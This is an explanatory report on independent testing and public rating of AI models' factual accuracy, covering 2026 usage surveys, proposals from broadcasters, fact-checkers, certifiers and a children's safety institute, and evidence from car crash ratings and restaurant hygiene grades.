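# Independent accuracy testing and public rating of AI models

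## What does it mean to test an AI model's accuracy from outside?

In independent accuracy testing, people outside the companies that make AI models check how often the models state things that are false. A tester writes a set of questions, establishes the right answers, puts the questions to several models, marks the replies and publishes the results. AI companies run similar tests and usually announce scores when they release a new model, but an outside tester has no model to sell. Several organisations also want to give the public a rating it can read at a glance, as crash-test programmes do for cars.

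Accuracy is narrower than trustworthiness. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) defines factuality as agreement between what a model writes and established facts. The scheme it cites divides trustworthiness into eight dimensions, including truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. A model could therefore do well on every accuracy test and still leak private data.

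### Models and assistants

A model is the trained system that produces text. The developer (the company that makes and sells it) trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how a text continues. The model generates its answer to a question a small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different wording, and sometimes different facts.

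Most people use AI models through an assistant, or chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which combines a model with the developer's standing instructions, a web search tool and an interface. Each of these additions can change the answer. If the developer instructs the model to be brief, its reply may leave out an exception needed to make the answer correct. Two products can run on the same model while only one searches the web before answering. Some products also send easy-looking questions to a smaller, cheaper model, and the user may not notice.

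What an outside tester can examine depends heavily on the product. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are generated summaries that appear above search results. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a study from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, reports that Google switches them off for certain news queries, especially on breaking news, and shows a row of press articles instead. British users who searched for the latest on the Iran war got the articles, while more general searches related to the war could still bring up a summary. As of March 2026, Google had not launched the feature in France.

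A tester has to decide whether to test a model or the app built on it. Software can query a model through its API, a programming interface, but this often bypasses the app's instructions and search tool. The result then describes the model, and a person who types the same question into the app may get a different answer. A finding such as "Gemini got it wrong" is incomplete without the product, the version, the date, and whether search was on.

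### Three kinds of accuracy

A model can answer a factual question from its training alone, which researchers call recall. The answer then depends on what the training text contained. The model can repeat misinformation from that text, and the text omits anything that happened after the developer collected it.

With web search, the system first retrieves pages and the model then writes an answer from them. This helps with recent facts, but the answer can now be wrong because the search returned a poor page or because the model misreported a good one. Wang and colleagues note that inaccurate, biased or outdated entries can likewise lower the performance of a system that retrieves from a stored database.

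Faithfulness is accuracy to a document that the user supplies, such as a contract to summarise, rather than to the world. A faithful summary of a mistaken report therefore repeats the mistake, and a summary that adds a correct detail the document never mentions is unfaithful.

The word "hallucination" now covers both problems. In older research on text generation, as Wang and colleagues explain, it meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Since chatbots arrived, people have mostly used it for any false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Two testers who both publish a "hallucination rate" may therefore have measured different things, and a model's score on summaries is a poor predictor of its accuracy on general knowledge with search switched off.

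To see how answers to a single question can go wrong, suppose the fictional town of Eastmere raised the price of a resident's parking permit from £60 to £75 a year on 1 April 2026. In June, somebody asks an assistant what a permit costs.

| Kind of answer | The answer | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| False | "A permit costs £90 a year." | Eastmere has never charged £90. |
| Outdated | "A permit costs £60 a year." | This was right until the end of March. |
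| True but badly sourced | "A permit costs £75 a year," with a link to the council's page on library opening hours | The price is right, but the page has nothing on permits. |
| Abstention | "I can't confirm the current price. The council's website should list it." | The answer contains no false statement, and no price either. |

A tester who checks only the number would pass the badly sourced answer and fail both the outdated £60 and the invented £90. That is good enough for the resident, since £60 will not buy a permit, but too coarse for anyone who wants to know what went wrong. A model answering from memory would be expected to say £60 if its training text dates from before April, and a web search would probably correct that. But a search might also produce the useless link. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which has begun to publish its own benchmark, therefore scores timeliness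 and transparency separately from factuality, as it explains in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. How many points the abstention should earn is disputed.

### Who runs the test

In a first-party test, the developer tests its own product. In a second-party test, a customer tests it, as when a hospital tries three assistants on its staff's real questions before signing a contract. In a third-party test, an organization that neither makes nor buys the product tests it.

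*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, compares developers' own tests with outside ones. Developers have better access because they hold the training data and internal records, and in 2024 their methods were also more mature. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Companies often keep their results private, and they may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. One engineering body told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

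Industry groups objected that requiring companies to publish everything they find would backfire, because a company that must publish every fault has a reason to look less hard for them. The groups have an interest in saying so, but their argument is plausible, and it supports outside testing more than it undermines it. If internal tests work best when their results stay private, the public needs results from tests that someone else runs.

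A customer such as a hospital has strong reason to test a model strictly, and its questions fit its own work better than any general benchmark could. But it has no duty to publish its findings, and they may be of little use to people who use the model for something else, such as asking about parking permits.

Some tests fit none of these descriptions neatly. Google DeepMind has made a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in December, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, that a rival's model leads it with 92.4%. For Google's own models, this is a first-party test. For the rival's model, it is nominally a third-party test, because Google neither makes that model nor, for this purpose, buys it, but as a competitor Google still has an interest in the result. The rival's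 lead is some evidence that Google tested fairly, but it is weak evidence because a developer still chooses what to measure and which results to release.

### Scores, rankings, ratings and certificates

Testers publish their findings in several forms, and readers easily take one for another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking method, and a benchmark score is one model's result on it, usually a percentage. On multiple-choice questions, the percentage is the share of right choices. For long answers, testers may split each text into single claims and report the share that are true. A test that requires the right answer every time is much stricter than one that takes an average. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent, its average score would be about 99%. Its chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about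 90%, and its chance of being right a hundred times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues compare older datasets, including a group for which ChatGPT wrote most of the answers. In that group, human markers found an error rate of 12.3% on one set of open-ended questions and 68.0% on another. So a score describes a model's performance on particular questions under particular marking rules. It is a poor estimate of how often the model will be wrong for a given user, unless that user's questions resemble the test's.

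Ranking models by score helps people choose between products, but it hides how far apart the scores are. The gap between first and second place may be large, or it may be smaller than the variation due to chance in which questions were picked. The top-ranked model may also not be good enough. Rojas reported a figure of 92.4% for the leading model, which seems to mean that it made a mistake at least once on about one easy question in thirteen.

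A consumer rating converts measurements into a few grades or stars for people who will never read the method. The rater has to decide how much each measurement counts. Suppose one assistant answers 95% of questions correctly but gives a sound source for only 60% of them, while another scores 90% on both. Which assistant deserves more stars depends on whether the rater thinks users will check the answers. Relying on the rater's judgement saves readers a lot of work, but they can't see how the rater made it unless the weights are published.

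A certificate shows only whether a product met a stated standard when an auditor examined it, not by how much or whether a competitor did better. One commenter told the NTIA that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions, presumably because these are safer to answer. Where a field has no agreed standard, the auditor has to weigh several factors, and the agency considered it critical in such cases to disclose the audit's scope and method. Certificates for AI assistants can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change the assistant's instructions or underlying model the week after the audit.

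### Use and trust in 2026

Demand for outside tests has grown with the use of AI assistants as a source of information. The newest international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covers the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Six of these nine countries have figures going back to 2024. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of its researchers, summarizes the report's main results.

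| Share of people who, in a given week, | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used generative AI at all | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| used it to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| used it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Getting information is the most common use. It includes researching a topic (24% of respondents) and getting answers to factual questions (18%), the activity that accuracy tests imitate most directly. Many more people come across generated answers without seeking them out. In the previous week, 57% had seen or used one in a search engine. Full Fact cites Google's own figure of 2.5 billion people using AI Overviews each month.

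News is a smaller use, and estimates of its size depend on the question. The Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before. Only 1% called AI their main source. *News Report 2026* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a higher figure of 21% of British adults. But Ofcom asked about the past month, and its survey is now worded to include news that people come across without looking for it. Ofcom put the AI question to its 5,397 adults for the first time this year, as Ponsford (2026) noted in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, so there is no earlier British figure to compare it with. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), which draws on interviews from autumn 2025, found that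 54% of British adults use AI tools in general, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24.

Trust in AI answers depends mostly on whether people use them. Simon writes that in the nine-country survey, 75% of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who had used it for news. The general public is warier. Across the 48 markets, only 20% trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. British adults rate news from AI services above news on social media for trust, accuracy and impartiality, but below every other kind of news Ofcom asked about.

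None of this is evidence about accuracy. People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so high trust among users is partly self-selection. Users who ask because they don't know the answer will also find it hard to notice a wrong one. And most people are drawn to AI by something other than reliability. Faster and easier answers were a main reason for using it for 64%, while only 21% said that they got more reliable information from it than from elsewhere.

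Users could check a chatbot's answers themselves by opening the sources, and some do. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news, so more than two in five of these users report clicking through regularly, though people tend to overstate such habits. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, and an inaccurate chatbot makes that check unreliable too.

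Some in the industry now accept the case for outside scrutiny in principle. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Microsoft AI's chief executive told the BBC there is broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors who have access to their systems and report to outsiders. That remark was about safety, but Full Fact applies the same reasoning to everyday facts, arguing that the public needs more than reassurances from the companies that build the tools.

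## Who proposes a public accuracy rating, and what would it consist of?

Proposals for outside testing range from working software to a single sentence in a press release. Few are about accuracy alone. Some also cover political bias or energy use, and others deal mainly with children's safety. They also differ on whether to test the bare model or the assistant built on it, and on whether the public should get a grade, a report or a certificate.

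### Two American designs from 2023

The most technically detailed design is the "evaluation authority", which Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2023) proposed in the slides *AI Evaluation Authorities*. They defined it as a set of secure, automated tests that a trusted organisation maintains to set safety standards or rankings and revise them over time. They presented it as a "Consumer Reports" for AI models, after the American magazine that tests household goods. They worked at IQT Labs, a subsidiary of In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit investor for the US national security agencies, and at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the UL group known for testing electrical goods.

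The idea grew out of how much work it took to audit models by hand. IQT Labs explained in a blog post that eight people had spent several months auditing a single language model, RoBERTa. People had to decide what could go wrong, but once they had turned a risk into a dataset and some code, software could run the same test on any similar model with almost no extra work.

*AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), the paper that followed the slides, describes how a test would run. The owner uploads a packaged model, or the tester picks one from a public library. The authority's software then runs the model on a dataset the owner never sees and produces a dated report containing only summary results. Chadda and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks, which stop measuring well once developers use them as targets for improving their models. A developer who learns only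 that a model does badly on Somali names has to fix the general weakness, because there is no list of failed questions to train on.

The prototype's one test for language models compared how well three of them identified personal names that are common in different languages. The team released the software openly so that other auditors could set up their own authorities. It didn't recommend any of the three models, because the best choice depends on the use and because it thought any fixed threshold of "good enough" would be hard to defend. A buyer who wants a quick recommendation would therefore get less help from this report than from the magazine.

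The design would need changes before it could measure factual accuracy. The right answers for names don't change, but the price of Eastmere's parking permit does, so a tester would have to keep establishing new ones, and the cost of each round would not fall to almost nothing. The design also suits models whose owners are willing to hand them over. The developer of a leading commercial model would have to give up its most valuable property, and an assistant that searches the live web is hard to isolate on someone else's computers.

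Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposed a consortium that would test AI models and keep rewriting its tests as the models improved. Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, modeled it on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959 and which crash-tests cars. The consortium would have to hire experts whom AI companies also want, and earn enough public trust to contradict both developers and officials. Frazier was open to a government body, a private one or a mixture.

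Regulators would be the main readers of the results, though the public would see them too. Frazier worried that AI companies held nearly all the information about their own models, and he pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without useful details of its training data or methods. He did not single out accuracy. One benchmark he praised, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of visual puzzles, and a model could solve all of them and still get facts such as parking charges wrong.

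Frazier conceded that cars and AI differ. A crash is immediate and visible, and the public understands what causes it, while harm from AI may build up over years. This difference is a serious problem for crash-testing AI for catastrophic risks, but much less of a problem for an accuracy test, because anyone with the council's price list can find out in a minute that an answer is wrong.

### Monitoring by broadcasters, researchers and fact-checkers

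The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, wants regular checks on what AI assistants tell people about the news. In its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU called continuing independent monitoring essential because AI develops so fast, and said it was looking for ways to repeat its research on a rolling basis.

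The release does not describe the monitoring further, but the study it announced gives a fair idea of what it would involve. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether answers were accurate and well sourced, separated opinion from fact, and gave enough context. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The study repeated a smaller exercise that the BBC had published on its own in February 2025.

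Besides monitoring, the EBU wants national and European regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. In July 2026, at a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva, it asked for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies on the accuracy of generated news, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Its formal request to the meeting, however, was that governments recognise public broadcasters as a "trust anchor" in their AI policies. Broadcasters know better than most people whether an answer misreports their own stories, but they also compete with assistants for an audience, which is a good reason for somebody else to re-mark a sample of the answers.

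Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 prompts about British public services to a range of models and compared the replies with official government pages. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the institute's director of research, Elena Simperl, asking for "more independent benchmarks, more public testing" and more research into making answers precise and reliable. Simperl did not propose a new organisation or a rating. The study showed that an outsider can test at this scale when the government has already published the right answers.

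At the event that launched the study, Andrew Dudfield, the head of AI at Full Fact, argued that testers should judge trustworthiness from the position of the person relying on the information. Full Fact tries to do this with its own benchmark. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The benchmark scores factuality, timeliness, transparency, consistency (whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings) and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. For the first report, the team marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, and it plans further reports over the next year. Of the accuracy projects described here, this is the closest to a running public service, although 22 questions are very few and they concern British life.

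### A private certificate

Forum AI, a testing organisation led by the former Meta executive Campbell Brown, wants independent assessors with no financial stake in the outcome to certify AI models. The assessors would put thousands of questions on contested topics to each model and mark the answers with rubrics that experts had helped to write. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares AI companies with the American meatpackers of the 1890s, whose customers could not tell what was in a sealed can. Similarly, a user who sees a handful of answers cannot tell whether a model leans to one side across thousands. Developers that passed could show the certification to customers, and it might give them some protection in court.

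The history supports Forum AI's account of the problem better than its proposed solution. Congress cleaned up the meat trade by passing a law, and drug companies need a public agency's approval before they can sell a medicine. Forum AI nevertheless prefers private certifiers, arguing that AI changes faster than governments act. It points out that private laboratories do much of the testing behind drug approvals, and that a private body grants LEED certificates for environmentally sound buildings. But the laboratories' results go to an agency that can refuse approval, and LEED is voluntary, so a builder who expects to fail can choose not to apply. If certification of AI models were also voluntary, developers could keep the models that most needed testing out of it, and the public would learn least about those.

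Large customers could change that by insisting on a certificate. Forum AI cites a US government memo that requires federal agencies to make sure the models they use are neutral, truth-seeking and accurate. Forum AI argues that an agency that relies on the vendor's own evaluation leaves the problem to the vendor instead of solving it.

Brown also wants any federal framework to make companies disclose which datasets they use, how they check accuracy, and how much each major update changes a model's results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025). Disclosing the effects of updates would especially help outside testers, who otherwise have to find out for themselves when earlier results no longer apply. Forum AI has built benchmarks for politics, geopolitics, health and personal finance, so it would itself be a candidate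 for the certifier role it describes.

### Crash tests for children's AI

The best-funded proposal focuses on children. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit known for advising parents on films and games, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. A week later Margrethe Vestager, the former European competition commissioner, co-hosted the summit at the Danish Parliament that introduced it to Europe. The institute, which explicitly models its work on car crash tests, will write safety standards, test the AI products that children use most and publish the results. *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, a CNN report by Duffy, puts its starting budget at $20 million a year, partly funded by AI companies.

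The institute builds on the work of Common Sense Media, which has rated AI products since 2023, as Dixon (2026) recounts in *What we've learned from three years of testing AI*. Common Sense Media has assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. Its reports place each tool on a scale from "minimal risk" to "unacceptable", using measures that include children's safety, use of data and trustworthiness. The standards for the institute's new tests were still being prepared in June 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, confirms that the institute plans to assign ratings as well as publish research.

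Accuracy is only a small part of these plans, though parents worry about it. Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026) describes a poll in four European countries in which more than four in five parents expressed concern about each of six possible harms from AI, including inaccurate information.

The institute will also publish tests that developers can run on their own models, in contrast to the evaluation authority's locked dataset. Developers can use these tests to find and fix faults before children encounter them, but can also train their models to pass. The institute could avoid this problem by keeping other questions private for its own ratings.

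Some journalists doubted that the comparison with cars would hold. In *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, a Euronews report, Hajdari (2026) observed that the institute had not yet said what a crash test for a chatbot looks like. Hajdari added that AI products update continuously and behave differently in different contexts. Duffy similarly said that a car may change little after it goes on sale, while an AI model can gain new capabilities and risks every week or month. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told CNN that a separate institute could test often enough to keep up. That is a reasonable answer on updates, if the budget lasts, but it does not address context. A teenager in a long, distressed conversation may get a different response than a tester who types one prepared question.

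The technology blogger Gruber (2026) hoped that the crash tests would work better than the cookie notices across European websites, which Gruber blamed on Vestager. The comparison is loose because regulation led to those notices, whereas a charity cannot compel anyone to display anything. It is still a useful warning for label designers, because people soon stop reading a notice they see everywhere.

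Dixon writes that there are no broadly accepted standards for what "safe" AI means, so the institute has to create a standard before it can measure anything. An accuracy rating would avoid part of this criticism because testers can look up the correct answers to questions such as what a parking permit costs.

### A label where people choose

In *AI scoring beyond technical performance*, written for the design studio Clever°Franke, Keeley and Noothout propose and illustrate a label that grades AI models from A to F on performance, sustainability and ethics. The grades are coloured green to red, like those on a fridge's energy label. They appear separately in a triangle rather than as an average, so readers can see when a model has an A for performance but an E for ethics.

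The designers would put the label where people choose a product, such as in a browser extension or a model-selection menu. They argue that detailed comparison sites already exist and that few consumers will look one up before opening a chatbot. They are probably right, and the other proposals have given this less attention. But the label counts accuracy only as part of a performance grade that also includes speed, so a B could go to a slow, accurate model or a fast, inaccurate one. The published images are mock-ups not based on test results, and the designers admit that finding comparable measurements would take substantial research.

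### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who would test | What they would test | Languages | What the public would see | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation authority, Chadda and colleagues | A trusted outside body | Models that owners upload or tester selects | Prototype used names from several languages | A dated report without a recommendation | Open software and a prototype |
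| Benchmarking consortium, Frazier | A new public, private or mixed body | Models, and AI's effects on society | Not specified | Published test results | A written proposal |
| Rolling news monitoring, EBU | Journalists, if it follows the 2025 study | Assistants | 14 in the 2025 study | Shares of answers with problems | One international study, after a BBC round |
| Certification, Forum AI | A private certifier | Models | Not specified | A certificate | Expert benchmarks in four fields |
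| More public testing, Open Data Institute | Not specified | Models | English in its own study | Published benchmarks | One study of British public services |
| Trust benchmark, Full Fact | Fact-checkers and data scientists | Chatbots | English | Reports on five criteria | A first report on 22 questions |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media | Its own staff and partners | Products that children use | Not specified | Ratings and guides for parents | Risk ratings since 2023; new standards in preparation |
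| A-to-F label, Keeley and Noothout | Not specified | Models and AI tools | Not specified | Three letter grades | Mock-ups |

Developers can refuse to take part in some tests, depending mostly on what the tester examines. Anyone can put questions to an assistant that is on sale, so the broadcasters, Full Fact and the children's institute can test one without the developer's agreement. An evaluation authority needs the owner's cooperation to test a model that is not public, and a certifier normally waits for an application.

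Some campaigners want proof of accuracy to be mandatory. At the Geneva event, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation asked that AI systems affecting children be "demonstrably safe, accurate, and effective" before they reach the market, with the burden of proof on the companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. These audits check compliance with the law, so a company could presumably pass one even if its assistant got everyday facts wrong.

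The auditing institute AVERI supported the law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports his suggestion that, even without legislation, insurers or investors could force companies to accept safety audits.

### What the developers say

Developers repeatedly spoke in favour of outside testing in 2026, nearly always in connection with safety. Full Fact has taken up the remarks about independent auditors that Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made to the BBC. According to Full Fact, Suleyman wanted the auditors to report to regulators, academics and other experts, and ruled out using people embedded within the companies. In *Microsoft AI chief*, a September interview for Fortune, Herrera (2026) quotes a similar call for laboratories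 to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are.

Two days before that interview appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company, which sounds close to what Suleyman ruled out. The two positions may be compatible if it matters who employs the evaluators but not where they work. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had floated such schemes for years but still had to find a neutral third party and figure out how embedded evaluation would work in practice.

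OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for external safety checks while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, which helps fund the children's institute, said at the institute's launch that "independent evaluation and public accountability matter". Google has taken part in a pilot in which, according to three of its DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That would meet the main demand of the 2023 evaluation authority, which was to keep the questions from the company whose model is being tested.

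Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. That worry makes sense when an evaluator has seen a company's internal records, but it would be a weak reason to withhold a list of wrong answers that any customer could have obtained by asking the model the same questions.

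Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, has suggested that rival laboratories check one another's models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026). Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a competitor that will test their own model next.

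## Do crash tests and consumer ratings improve products?

Many advocates of public AI ratings take car crash tests as their model. Cars have become far safer since independent testers began publishing crash results, and people in cars with higher star ratings are less likely to die in a collision. It is harder to establish how much of that improvement the ratings caused. Public grades for restaurants and heart surgeons have a weaker record.

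### How a car gets its stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) runs a voluntary safety rating. It cannot test every model, but around 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Each member organisation pays for at least one test a year, usually of a model that is important in its own market. Carmakers also often ask to have their own models rated. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car pays for the tests, but who pays does not affect which version is chosen.

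Euro NCAP normally tests the best-selling version of a car, with only the safety equipment that comes as standard across Europe, so a carmaker can't earn stars with an expensive extra that few people order or a safety feature that stops working when a subscription lapses. The carmaker can pay for a second rating that includes an optional safety pack, but it must commit to fitting the pack to at least half the cars it sells, and its advertising must also show the basic rating.

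The test car must match the cars on sale. Ideally, Euro NCAP takes it from a dealer, a distribution centre or the production line, but carmakers often want a rating ready for the launch, which makes this difficult. Euro NCAP chooses how to obtain the car and selects it at random. It also requires the latest software and publishes the version number. If inspectors find a prototype part, Euro NCAP withholds the rating until a retest. For the carmaker's next two models, it then selects test cars by stricter methods, such as taking them from dealers' stock, at least a month after customers start receiving the model.

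Independent laboratories run the tests. The sponsor normally picks the laboratory, but no make of car can go to the same one more than three times in a row. Technicians crash the cars with dummies inside, and sensors in the dummies measure how well the car would have protected people. Technicians also check on a track whether the car brakes for other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and they examine whether rescuers could open the doors after a crash. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages worth 100 points each, with five-star thresholds that rise over the first years of the new scheme.

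| Stage | What earns the points | Five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring of occupants (30), driver engagement (30), driver assistance (40) | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions (60), leaving the lane (20), low-speed collisions (20) | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact (40), side impact (35), rear impact (5), pedestrians and cyclists (20) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
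| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information (40), automatic response after a crash (25), getting people out (35) | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A car's star rating depends on its weakest stage relative to that stage's threshold. Every threshold drops by ten points for each star below five. Suppose a car scores 62 for Safe Driving, 74 for Crash Avoidance, 88 for Crash Protection and 81 for Post-Crash Safety. It would get five stars in 2026, four in 2027 and three in 2028, without any change to the car. Its high score for Crash Protection would not prevent the drop, because Euro NCAP transfers at most five surplus points from a stage, and only to a neighbouring one. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, but uses it only to name the best cars of the year.

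Euro NCAP also tries to stop a good total score from hiding a dangerous fault. If a crash test shows poor protection for any body region, such as the driver's chest, Euro NCAP colours that region red and the car can't get more than four stars. An accuracy rating with the same rule could deny top marks to an assistant that answered nearly everything correctly but invented its sources.

Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years. A rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, so two five-star cars in a showroom may have met different standards. But without the updates, the stars would eventually stop separating good cars from bad ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American insurers' testing body, dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because virtually every car was earning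 the top grade.

Consumer magazines are more independent of manufacturers. Consumer Reports in the United States and Which? in Britain buy the products they test without telling the seller who they are, so a maker can't send a specially prepared sample. Neither sells advertising to manufacturers. Consumer Reports also asks its members how products have held up in use, which a short laboratory test can't measure. The National Academies cite a 1999 survey in which 29% of people named Consumer Reports as a source of car safety information, compared with 17% who named carmakers.

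### Do the ratings match what happens on the road?

Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared Euro NCAP's star ratings with injuries in real two-car collisions. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer for severe and fatal injuries than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference for minor injuries, and they warned that the stars might not predict injuries equally well for every car model.

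Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police. Compared with people in two-star cars, those in five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, a 42% lower risk of permanent medical impairment and a 40% lower risk of death. The figure for deaths is the least certain, with a margin of 16 percentage points either way.

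These comparisons show that the tests measure something relevant to safety, but they don't show that publishing the results made cars safer. Two-star cars are probably older on average, and their owners may drive differently. However, one study of 1,259 people in crashes similar to the tests found no significant relationship between the scores and deaths or severe injuries, though its margins of error were wide enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

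The American evidence adjusts for more of these differences. IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. They found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated cars, and drivers of acceptable-rated cars were 11% less likely, so a buyer would have gained almost nothing by choosing a good-rated car over an acceptable-rated one.

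IIHS has also estimated how many lives its own programme has saved. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, asked how many more people would have died if the share of rated cars with a good grade had never risen. They calculated the protective effect of a good grade, E, by comparing deaths per registered vehicle:

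E = 1 − (death rate in good-rated cars ÷ death rate in all other rated cars)

If D people died in rated cars in a given year, and the share of good-rated cars had risen from G₀ to G, the number of lives saved that year would be:

D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

For example, if a good grade cuts the risk of death by 20%, the share of good-rated cars has risen from 10% to 90%, and 1,000 people die, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.82, or about 195 lives saved. Schumacher and colleagues applied it to IIHS's front, side and roof tests and estimated 48,352 lives saved between 1999 and 2024. They valued those lives at $538 billion, compared with the $600 million that insurers had paid towards IIHS and its sister institute.

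The calculation assumes the tests caused the whole rise in good grades, although regulations and government crash tests were also pushing carmakers to build safer cars. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate these influences by comparing only cars with certain safety features, such as airbags, and by analyzing people with and without seat belts separately. They did not adjust for drivers' ages or vehicles' weights. IIHS also has an interest in reporting a large number. But even if the tests caused only a tenth of the rise, they would have saved nearly 5,000 lives, at a cost far below the value that American officials place on that many lives.

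### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles gave researchers a better chance to isolate the effect of publishing results. Health officials had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows.

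In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness, which they estimated the cards had cut by 20%.

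Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after that last result was published, and officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) could identify in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on the result with an experiment in Seattle, but they calculated that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect there, so they went back to the Los Angeles data.

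Jin and Leslie measured the change in illness in Los Angeles after restaurant grades were introduced and subtracted the change in the rest of California. This works only if illness would have followed the same path in both places without the grades. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that the paths had differed. The state's largest salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles was already falling from a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, and found almost the same apparent effect.

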